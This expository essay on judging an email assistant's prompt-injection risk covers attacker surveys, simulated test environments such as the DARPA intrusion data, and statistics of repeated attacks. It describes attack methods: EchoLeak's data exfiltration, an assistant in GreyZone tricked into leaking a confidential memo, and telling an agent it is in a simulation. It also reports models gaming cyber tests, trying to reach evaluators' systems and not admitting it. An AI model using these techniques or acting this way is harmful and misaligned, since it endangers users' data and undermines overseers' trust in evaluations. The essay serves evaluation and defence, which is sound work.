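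They also compared the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that companies allow. Of 11 attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, but about 24% allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, which is enough for any of these eight attacks.

Research on data poisoning also often assumed more access than many real attackers would have. In most of the papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but 71.6% of survey respondents said that outsiders couldn't access theirs. Attackers could still poison the public data that many companies train on, or the existing models that 48.1% of respondents took from someone else and trained further.

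The survey is weak evidence about the email assistant. Grosse and colleagues collected the answers between April and July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Anyone can send text to an email assistant, but a stranger usually can't see what it does with the text, and only 7.4% of respondents described a system like that. The sample also leaned heavily towards Europe and North America, and respondents could report only the routes they knew about.

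Companies also did not seem to restrict access for security reasons. Respondents who knew more about security gave outsiders about as much access as those who knew less. A company might therefore open up its system for commercial reasons without anyone reconsidering the threat model.

### When a robust model is worth the cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, which are hard to fool with altered inputs. Robust models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

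Their argument rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Attacks always succeed against the ordinary model, but succeed against the robust one only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. The expected costs per input are then

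ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp] × (1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models are equally good when z = A × p. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the cost of the extra training.

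The result changes a great deal if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs r times as much, the break-even point becomes

z = A × p × r / (1 − p + p × r).

With r = 10, the company could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. With r = 100, it could give up nearly 48. But if only one input in 100,000 is an attack, it could give up less than a tenth of a point, even with r = 100. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

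The recommendation therefore depends on p, which Raff and colleagues mostly estimate by judgment. They think attackers rarely have full knowledge of a model, and that those who do usually have easier options. For example, someone who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could change the patient's record instead. But they consider it realistic for attackers with limited knowledge of a model to alter its inputs. The calculation also treats p as fixed, but p will rise when a fraudster finds an input that works and sends it again.

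Their practical advice doesn't depend much on the estimates. They recommend cheaper protections outside the model, such as restricting who can submit inputs, adding hand-written rules, and checking a random sample of the model's decisions. For the email assistant, these measures would be similar to the limits on actions that held up best against AutoDojo.

### The case for assuming the worst

Security testers have reasons to assume a stronger attacker than any they have seen. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A company can't choose who attacks its AI assistant, and it may use the assistant for years.

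Attackers also adapt to defences. *CrawlPhish*, a study of 112,005 phishing sites from mid-2018 to mid-2019, found that 31.3% ran code in the visitor's browser to hide the phishing page from automated scanners. Some of this code revealed the page only after the visitor did something a scanner wouldn't do. The share of sites using such code rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because the phishers adapted quickly but used ordinary web programming to do it.

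Attack tools also spread, and once someone has packaged a difficult attack, other people can use it without the skill to invent it. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe how programs such as Metasploit collect many attack tools in one place for security testers. They think such collections help defenders more than attackers, but acknowledge legitimate concerns about malicious use.

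Gradient methods can also be worth the effort. They worked in the Gmail study, although Nasr and colleagues note that a real attacker might use trial and error instead. Their attack was a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that criminals use these methods.

Even Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their standard security. They already recommend robust models for some governments, banks and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products.

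Worst-case testing is better for finding out whether a defence can fail, while evidence about real attackers is better for deciding which weakness to fix first. A company that prepared only for the worst case might spend its whole budget defending against gradient attacks while its staff kept falling for fake invoices.

The dispute also matters less for prompt injection than for the attacks that started it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against programs that look for intruders in network traffic, because attackers can't see or query the model and the features of network traffic constrain one another. The sender of an email faces few such constraints. The participants in Gray Swan's competition broke every model by writing text, which an ordinary fraudster can also do. The fact that real attackers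 don't compute gradients therefore does little to protect a company with an email assistant.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Many attacks known as "real-world" are demonstrations by researchers. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Only one was clearly a crime for profit. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In most of the others, researchers attacked a system or reported a weakness to its owner. Another case was a dispute between Google and Microsoft about copied search results.

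Raff and colleagues excluded cases in which people attacked a system by hand, without using machine learning. One such case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist posts. The remaining eight cases therefore show little about how often people attack AI systems, because they exclude the simple methods that real attackers seem to prefer.

The best-known demonstration of an attack on a product like the company's is EchoLeak, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025. An outsider could make the assistant leak internal data by sending one email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. EchoLeak shows that such an attack could work on a widely used commercial assistant, but it isn't an example of malicious use.

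Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no documented case in which a malicious attacker had caused harm with gradient-based adversarial examples in a working product. They note that the 2013 paper that drew attention to adversarial examples had more than 18,000 citations by January 2025. People who try to fool cameras usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

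A lack of documented cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Criminals, unlike researchers, want to hide their attacks, and victims have little reason to disclose them. Many victims may never find out they were attacked. If an injection makes the email assistant forward a file, the log may look the same as when a user asks it to. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how easily they could detect attacks, but the answers averaged about 50 on a scale from 1 to 100 and weren't informative enough to use.

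A count of the hidden instructions on public web pages would be only partly useful. It would include jokes, researchers' tests and attempts to influence search results, and it would miss injections sent by private email. It also wouldn't show how many attempts succeed, which the company needs to know.

### Attacks that combine AI and ordinary flaws

EchoLeak also shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. The email's instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. The assistant then put internal data into the address of an image, and the user's browser sent that data out when it automatically loaded the image. The attack got past a rule that blocked images from unknown sites by going through a Microsoft address that the rule allowed. A test that only checked whether the model obeyed an injection would have missed the flaws that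 let the data out.

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers use the easiest weakness, whether it is in the AI or in the software around it. A red team, a group that plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences, should therefore do the same. In a review of published work that they cite, none of the 69 papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses or exploiting them.

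Testing each part separately can mislead because a system can be secure even if one of its parts isn't, or insecure even if each part is secure on its own. For example, an attacker might steal an employee's password and ask the assistant to find every message about payments. She wouldn't need an injection, so even an injection success rate of 0% would not protect the company.

Some researchers want to keep AI testing separate from conventional security testing. They argue that AI differs so much from other software that conventional methods would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't separate the two. Theirs is a position paper, with no experiment showing that a combined team finds more flaws than two separate teams, but EchoLeak is a good example of what separate teams could miss.

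### Whether AI makes strong attacks cheap

The realism argument assumes that sophisticated attacks cost too much for most criminals. Suppose it costs F to prepare an attack and c to send it to each of N targets. If a share s of the attempts succeeds and each success is worth v, the attack makes a profit when

s × v > c + F/N.

Suppose preparing a good injection takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, each email costs one cent to send, and a success is worth $500. With 1,000 targets, the attacker breaks even if about one email in 250 succeeds. If an AI system cuts the preparation cost to $20, about one in 17,000 is enough. If the vendor's 1% means that one email in a hundred succeeds, the attack would be profitable at either preparation cost, although a criminal would still choose ordinary phishing if it paid better.

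AI may help attackers most with preparation. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says that the expensive part for criminals is not finding an adversarial example but building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature. AI systems that write software could make such tools cheaper to build, and programs such as AutoPI and AutoDojo already vary injections automatically.

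Cheaper attacks don't always lead to more attacks, however. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that encourage criminals to adopt AI: lower costs, the ability to attack more people at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of getting past defences. AI-written phishing emails seemed to offer all four, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw phishing fall sharply that year and attributed this to the closure of Freenom, which provided free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails had never held phishers back, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

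Herley argues that scammers may write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI system's emails are would measure something those scammers don't want.

For prompt injection, the main obstacle for real attackers may be a lack of feedback, because a stranger who emails a company usually doesn't find out whether an injection worked. But an attacker who can practise on her own copy of the company's AI assistant has much the same advantages as a research attacker, and a test that denied her feedback would be unrealistic. Her practice will be a less reliable guide to what works on the company's assistant if the vendor sells only to customers it has checked, or if the company has added defences that her copy lacks.

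## How the test environment differs from the place of use

Even if the vendor has tested the right model in the right harness against a realistic attacker, the test mailbox is made up. It contains invented messages from invented colleagues instead of years of real mail, and a script usually plays the user. An injection might work more often or less often in the company's own mailboxes.

Network security researchers encountered this problem more than twenty years ago. Their experience is unusually well documented because the evaluators shared their simulated data and other people examined it critically.

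### A simulated Air Force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. These systems monitor a computer network and raise an alarm when they detect signs of an attack. The tests had to include ordinary traffic as well as attacks, because a system that raised an alarm at everything would catch every attack but be useless.

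In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe building a private network that imitated a small Air Force base and its connection to the internet. They didn't use real traffic because attacking a working network and recording the result would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network. Removing the private information from a recording would have meant checking every email, file transfer and web session, and attacks added to the recording afterwards could have left telltale traces.

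The evaluators used software to simulate hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers, and a few real machines to simulate thousands. Some emails came from public mailing lists. A program generated others by stringing words together so that word pairs appeared as often as they did in about 10,000 real emails. Simulated programmers edited and compiled code, simulated secretaries edited documents, and human actors did more complex jobs, such as upgrading software. The mix of traffic and its daily rise and fall resembled those of real bases. The evaluators left out firewalls because they wanted to test how well systems detected attacks, not prevented them.

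In the 1998 evaluation, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the kinds of attack included in their training data, while raising ten false alarms a day. They missed roughly half of the new attacks that broke into a machine from outside or put a service out of action.

### What McHugh objected to

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), called the work the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation he knew of, but criticised nearly every part of it. His main objection concerned the false alarms, which come from ordinary traffic. The measured rate therefore means little unless the simulated traffic triggers the detectors about as often as real traffic would. He found no published evidence that anyone had checked this.

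Real networks carry many odd or malformed packets (the small units in which data travels) that come from faulty software rather than attackers. Researchers call these packets "crud", and as far as McHugh could tell, the simulation had none. It also seemed to have far too little traffic. The four days of training data he sampled averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500.

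The evaluation also included similar numbers of several kinds of attack, although in practice simple probes were by far the most common. Most attacks were aimed at a few machines, so a developer who noticed this could have reduced false alarms by watching only those machines, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

McHugh asked whether the artificial setting mattered and answered "Perhaps and perhaps not." Experimenters often use contrived settings to control for other influences, but he argued that they then have to show that the setting didn't affect the result. A small pilot study would have been one way to do this. McHugh showed only that the simulation could have misled people, not that it did.

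### A detector that shouldn't have worked

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) wrote a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work" and ran it on the 1999 data. The detector reads a single byte of each packet sent to open a connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. It then raises an alarm whenever a new value appears, at most once a minute.

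The best version used the third byte of the sender's internet address and detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. In the official evaluation, the top four systems had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university department's server. The same detector caught no attacks. It also raised no false alarms, presumably because the real traffic used in training already contained every value of that byte.

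The simulated traffic was much too uniform, as a comparison of its attack-free weeks with the university's traffic shows.

| Feature of incoming traffic | Different values in the simulation | Different values in the real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live counter | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window size (how much data the sender can accept at once) | 7 | 523 |
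| Browsers and other web programs | 5 | 807 |

Nearly half of the real addresses appeared in only one connection, while none of the simulated ones did. The real sample had about four times as many connection requests, but that can't account for a difference this large.

Uniform traffic makes anything new look suspicious. The more serious detectors that Mahoney and Chan had built score an unfamiliar value as

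score = t × n / r,

where t is the time since the last unfamiliar value, n is the number of training examples and r is the number of different values among them. For the outside addresses, n/r is 50,650/29, or about 1,750, in the simulation. In the real traffic it is 210,297/24,924, or about 8. For the same t, a new address therefore scores about 200 times as high in the simulation. The gap would be wider in practice, because new addresses keep arriving on a real network and t stays small.

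Some clues were accidents of the simulation. A packet's time-to-live counter starts at a set number and drops by one at each router. In many of the simulated attacks, it was one lower than in the ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this was because the evaluators generated the attacks and the ordinary traffic on different physical machines. A detector could learn to identify these attacks from this difference alone.

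They also tested five real detectors, four of them their own, on the simulated and the mixed traffic. They judged a detection legitimate if the feature that triggered it was related to the attack. Detecting an attack on a public website doesn't count if the detector flagged it only because the visitor was new, since public websites get new visitors all the time.

| Detector | Attacks detected in simulated traffic (legitimate) | Attacks detected in mixed traffic (legitimate) |
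|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| SPADE | 6 (2) | 1 (1) |

Mahoney and Chan considered most of the lost detections illegitimate, but every detector also lost some legitimate ones. Real traffic can hide a genuine sign of attack, either because harmless traffic contains the same sign or because false alarms bury it.

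The evidence is limited because the real traffic came from one server behind a firewall, was about three years newer than the simulation, and contained some attacks. The paper also calls its rules for legitimate detections somewhat subjective. These limits do not help explain how a one-byte detector could match the best systems of 1999.

### Repairing the data with real traffic

Mixing was also their proposed repair. If the simulation contains r_S different values of some feature and the real traffic contains r_R, the number in the mixture, r_M, must satisfy

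max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

For the outside addresses, r_M is between 24,924 and 24,953, so the mixture is at least as varied as the real traffic and there is no need to remove the simulated part.

Mixing real traffic into the simulation doesn't help where the real traffic has little to add. The university's server was a single machine, so it added only one destination address to the simulation's 16, and any accidental pattern in the simulated attacks' targets would remain. The server also had no telnet traffic (an old way to log in remotely), so mixing couldn't improve that part of the simulation. Whoever mixes the data must also make sure that the detector can't tell the two sources apart and treat them separately.

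KDnuggets (2007) reported that researchers kept using the original data because they had nothing better. Ten years after the 1999 evaluation, *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) still found new faults in the data, including extreme variation over time.

A test of the email assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every message from a stranger in the simulated mailbox contains an injection, while all the harmless mail comes from colleagues. A filter that blocks all mail from strangers would get a perfect score, but in the company's real mailboxes it would block messages from customers, job applicants and new suppliers.

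### Why good results seldom led to use

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why security teams rarely used machine learning to find unusual and possibly hostile network traffic, when it had done well in areas such as spam filtering and product recommendations. They thought the task was harder. Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new, and normal traffic varies so much that new patterns are often harmless.

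Mistakes also have worse consequences in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a security analyst has to spend time investigating each false alarm, and that time adds up quickly when attacks are rare. Even a correct alarm may show only that some traffic is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and find out why a detector succeeds as well as how often. Finding out why the detector succeeded would have quickly exposed the time-to-live accident.

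They argued from experience and did not count failed products. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, a recent review by Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, examined 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026 on defences that use generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from the real thing. The review classed 45.3% of the publications as offline proofs of concept and found none that demonstrated sustained validation in operation. Companies may use such defences without publishing the results, so the review doesn't show that nobody has made them work, but a buyer would find little published evidence that they do.

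### One attack in three log formats

The DARPA data differed from real traffic in so many ways that critics had trouble saying which differences mattered. ARENA, which supplied the five-part description of a test, changes only the log format. In its 2026 experiment, Barbieri and colleagues gave two simple defending programs the same attack recorded in three formats.

The attack was a five-stage ransomware intrusion. The intruder sends a deceptive email, runs commands with PowerShell (a Windows tool for administrators), looks through files, moves to another machine over the network, and contacts a server she controls. Barbieri and colleagues added three unrelated events and three legitimate ones that look like stages of the attack, then wrote out all 11 events in each format.

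The first format, from Elastic, keeps everything about an event in one nested document. The second, from Splunk, uses a flat record with different field names. The third, from osquery, splits some events into separate rows, so that one row describes a process (a running program) and another, with the same identification number, describes the network connection it made.

Both defending programs detected all five stages in every format, a detection score of 1.00. They also flagged the three harmless lookalikes every time, so only five of every eight alarms were correct. To stop an attack, a defender also has to know which process is responsible. Both programs named the right process for all five stages in the first two formats. In the third, one program did so for only three stages, a score of 0.60, because it could no longer name the process behind the move to another machine or the contact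 with the intruder's server.

The first program scored lower because it looked for the process in the same row as the suspicious event, and for those two stages the process was in another row. The second program used the identification number to join the rows and still scored 1.00, so the logs did contain the necessary information. An evaluator who measured only detection would have rated the two programs equally good.

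Barbieri and colleagues also varied the number of harmless lookalikes. With four copies of each, fewer than a third of the alarms were correct, but the first program's loss in the third format did not change. This is good evidence that the format, not confusion over the lookalikes, caused the loss.

The experiment has only five malicious events, so each missing process lowers the score by 0.20. Barbieri and colleagues also knew what one program lacked and chose a format that would expose it, so the result can't show how often a change of format harms the defending agents people actually use. The three "environments" were one list written in three formats, and no machines were attacked.

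One language model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also run through the same test. It detected every stage and named every process in the first two formats, but detected only one stage in five in the third. It also read more records than the test's limit, as both simple programs had. A single run is weak evidence about the model, but it shows that a change of format can affect detection itself.

### What simulations leave out

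The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The model plays the attacker in these tests, so an unrealistic setting distorts the estimate of how dangerous the model is. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (February 2025), Ghanem explained why the institute was moving beyond capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text on a vulnerable server.

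These exercises mostly use Linux servers, although company networks also contain Windows machines and other systems. Every machine can usually connect to every other. The exercises contain few false trails, and very few include good defensive monitoring. Ghanem said the first thing he would want to check was probably a model's ability to avoid getting caught. An exercise also ends when the model finds the string, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could get the data out or cause damage.

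A cyber range is a larger imitation of a real network. AISI planned ranges with several operating systems, firewalls between machines and working security monitors. Information useful to the attacker would be scattered across the network, so a document in one part might describe another. At the time, even these ranges started with the attacker already inside, so they didn't test whether the attacker could get in with a deceptive email or stolen password. Real attacks often fail at that step.

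Most of these omissions make the model look more dangerous than it would be against a defended network. Omissions can also make it look less dangerous, because real networks have forgotten machines and careless settings that the test's designers didn't think to include, and any of these might give an attacker an easier way in.

Realistic ranges are rare partly because they are expensive. Ghanem suggested that the people who can build them are mostly busy defending real networks.

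*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in conditions closer to real use, with ten applications that other people developed. One is Inbox Zero, an email agent much like the company's assistant. The benchmark sets 46 goals for automated attack programs, such as getting the email agent to leak secrets or send phishing messages. It checks the application's own records to see whether an attack succeeded, because an agent may report actions it hasn't taken.

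Zhou and colleagues run the applications on their own machines and replace some outside services with simulations, which they acknowledge may lack behaviour or restrictions found in real use. Inbox Zero, for instance, runs on an imitation of Gmail. An imitation without Gmail's spam and malware checks would deliver attacks that the real service would stop, making the agent look less secure than it is.

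They have also reported only two attack runs so far. In one, an attack program sent ten messages to a coding agent and failed to get a password-like key. In the other, it joined a group chat as an ordinary staff member and tried to get a confidential memo about a merger. The staff member could not access the private agent that held the memo, but the group's shared assistant could.

The assistant refused at first. It searched for a project lead or manager who could approve the request and found nobody. The attacker then claimed to have the project lead's approval, and the assistant believed her. After her fifth message, it asked the private agent for the details, without saying who wanted them, and posted them to the group.

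This attack depended on permissions. The secret belonged to another agent that trusted the shared assistant, so a benchmark that tested the assistant alone would have missed the attack. But the simulation made the attack easier by leaving out the staff. A real company would probably have had a project lead for the assistant to ask, and a colleague in the chat might have objected.

Real users can also make an agent less secure. If the email assistant asks for approval before sending anything outside the company, a script playing the user in a test will answer according to its instructions, but an employee who has approved forty harmless messages that morning may approve the next one without reading it.

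Tools have side effects that a simulation may not reproduce. A simulated "send" button might only record that the assistant pressed it, while a real one could also trigger an automatic reply that tells the attacker her message got through. Zhou and colleagues reset each application between runs so that one attack can't influence the next. A real mailbox isn't reset, so a malicious message can stay there for months, and the assistant may read it again each time someone searches for a related subject.

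### Shortcuts that exist only in the test

The detectors in the DARPA evaluation learned accidental features of the simulation because their training happened to reward it. An AI agent can actively search for such features. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for this behaviour sometimes tried to take a forbidden shortcut in its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's own systems through an outside service.

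A successful shortcut makes a model look like a better hacker than it is, since a real victim's network has no testing software with the answer in it. AISI used another AI model to look for these attempts and says the search may have missed some, so the true rate could be higher. AISI also reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results. Asking the models about their behavior can't replace these checks, because they didn't reliably admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

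These figures measure how often models attempt shortcuts. They don't show whether the models knew that they were in a test.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment. The computer-generated emails of 1998 were good enough for testing intrusion detectors, but a language model would probably notice that they made little sense. Today's simulated mailboxes are more convincing, but they may still contain signs of a test, such as too few messages, companies with names like "Example Corp" and a password file that is implausibly easy to find.

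A model that recognizes a test could behave more or less safely than it would in deployment. If it has learned to be careful in safety tests, it might resist an injection that it would follow in a real mailbox. Or it might comply with a harmful request because the request appears to have no real consequences. The Gray Swan competition provides some evidence for the second possibility, since one participant successfully attacked nine models by telling the agent that it was inside a simulation.

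In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. The best models did much better than chance, but not as well as the people they were compared with. Newer models may well do better.

The effect of this on a security score is much less certain. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it is answering email. It may also recognise a famous benchmark from its training data but not a test that a company wrote last week. Even a model that does notice a test may behave no differently. An evaluator could measure the effect by running the same injections in an obviously artificial mailbox and in one that the model can't tell from real use, then comparing the success rates, but the second mailbox would be difficult to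 make.

### What simulation does well

Evaluators can reply that they use simulations for control and repeatability. Barbieri and colleagues could trace a failure to two missing links between rows only because everything else stayed the same. On a working network, the attack, the traffic and the staff would all have changed between trials. Zhou and colleagues need identical starting conditions to compare attack programs fairly. A test of whether an agent will delete a company's files also shouldn't be run on the only copy.

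A simulation is good for finding out why something fails, whether a particular change makes a system better or worse, and what happens in attacks too destructive to try for real. It can also show that the tested system has a weakness. It is much less useful for predicting how often attacks will succeed in one company's mailboxes, or how many harmless messages a filter will block there, because those numbers depend on details that the simulation's designer made up or left out.

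Simulated tests are only partly reliable for comparing products. When Mahoney and Chan added real traffic, the five detectors lost between 55% and 83% of their detections, but their order didn't change, so the simulated results had correctly identified the best of the five. But the one-byte detector had looked as good as the leading systems of 1999 until it was tested with real traffic, so a simulated ranking can still put a worthless product near the top.

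McHugh quotes a similar warning from Stephen Moshier, who had worked on programs that detect chosen words in recorded speech. Moshier found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid, because a different set of recordings gave a different winner. The results became stable only when the sets grew much larger. A company choosing between two email assistants could likewise check whether the same one wins in several simulated mailboxes that different people designed.

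## From an attack success rate to the risk in use

Suppose the company is satisfied that the vendor tested the right system in a realistic mailbox. It still knows only that 1% of attacks in the test succeeded. It wants to know how likely a successful attack is in the coming year and how much one would cost. The answers depend on how many times people attack, which route they take and what they are after. The figures for the email assistant in this section are illustrative.

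### Repeated attempts

As with the fake traffic signs, one success is enough. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 1% and N = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can send the assistant 100 emails will probably succeed.

But the vendor would also get 1% if the attack always worked on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Then the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds would still be only 1%, because an attack that fails once on a task will always fail on it. The company can't tell from the 1% which kind of assistant it is buying.

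Most systems are somewhere in between. If task i has its own success probability θᵢ, the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds within N independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ over all the tasks. For a given average θ, this share is largest when every task has the same θ. So 63% is the largest share of tasks, on average, that 100 attempts could break if the attacker doesn't learn from her failures. If she does, her later attempts will have a better than 1% chance of success, and the share can exceed 63%.

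Published results follow this pattern. The table compares them with the rate we would expect if every attempt had the same chance of success. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success with one attempt | Success with more attempts | Expected if every attempt had the same chance |
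|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% with 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% with 200 | Almost 100% |

The gap is small for 10 or 15 attempts but large for 100 or more, because by then the attacker has already succeeded on the easy cases and only the hard ones remain. The simple formula, applied to Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate, is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk from a hundred.

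Chouldechova and colleagues found that the risk from repeated tries can grow while the average success rate stays about the same. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 models, at each of 49 settings. At nearly every setting, about 20% of responses counted as successes. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but on others they raised the chance from almost zero to a small one. That increase hardly affects the average, but it makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

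### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Trying every task 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from fewer attempts. They assume that the θᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, the share of tasks that fall is then approximately

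1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When many tasks have a success probability close to zero, the exponent α is small and the share grows slowly.

Under this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of surviving tasks by the same factor, 10^(−α). For Opus 4.5, the surviving share fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. Another tenfold increase would leave about 21%, so attackers with 1,000 attempts would succeed in about 79% of tasks. This is a rough estimate, since two points can't show whether the curve fits.

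Feng and colleagues tested their method with 159 harmful requests, three attacking programs and two target models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the basic formula, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that if all 100 attempts at a request failed, no later attempt will succeed.

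They also found that the attack that does best on a single attempt can fall behind when the attacker makes many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on a single attempt than a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained model on 75%. An evaluator who used single-attempt results to choose the stronger attack would have picked the wrong one for estimating the danger from a persistent attacker.

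The Beta assumption doesn't always hold. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on nearly every try for some requests, only rarely for others, and never in 100 tries for a large share. A single Beta curve couldn't represent this pattern. The prediction for a larger number of attempts depends on whether success on that last group is impossible or only very rare, and 100 failed tries per request aren't enough to tell.

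### When no attack succeeds

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 300 test attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. A vendor with this result can't claim that its assistant is more secure than one with a true rate of 1%, because that assistant would also pass the test about one time in twenty.

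Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's original browser test, which had 129 scenarios according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a rate that would worry a company whose staff open thousands of web pages a day.

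The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the vendor's 300 emails are 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and a trick that fails in one wording usually fails in the others, the test gives little more information than ten independent tries. Ten such tries with no successful attack give an upper bound of 26%.

An upper bound on the attack success rate applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose her attacks at random. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible wordings gets past an AI assistant, and does so every time. A random sample of 300 wordings would have a 74% chance of missing all of these, and its vendor could then correctly report an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of a random wording. But an attacker who searches until she finds a wording that works will reuse it and succeed every time. Testing 3,000 random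 wordings would tighten the bound to 0.1%, but it still wouldn't apply to her.

The bound of 2.3% therefore doesn't conflict with the 3.8% success rate in Anthropic's newer browser test, which used attacks from a different source.

Evaluators can measure a rate against an adaptive attacker instead, but that rate applies only to the attacker they used. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic measured its own 1% rate against an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques. An attacker who invents a new technique could succeed more often.

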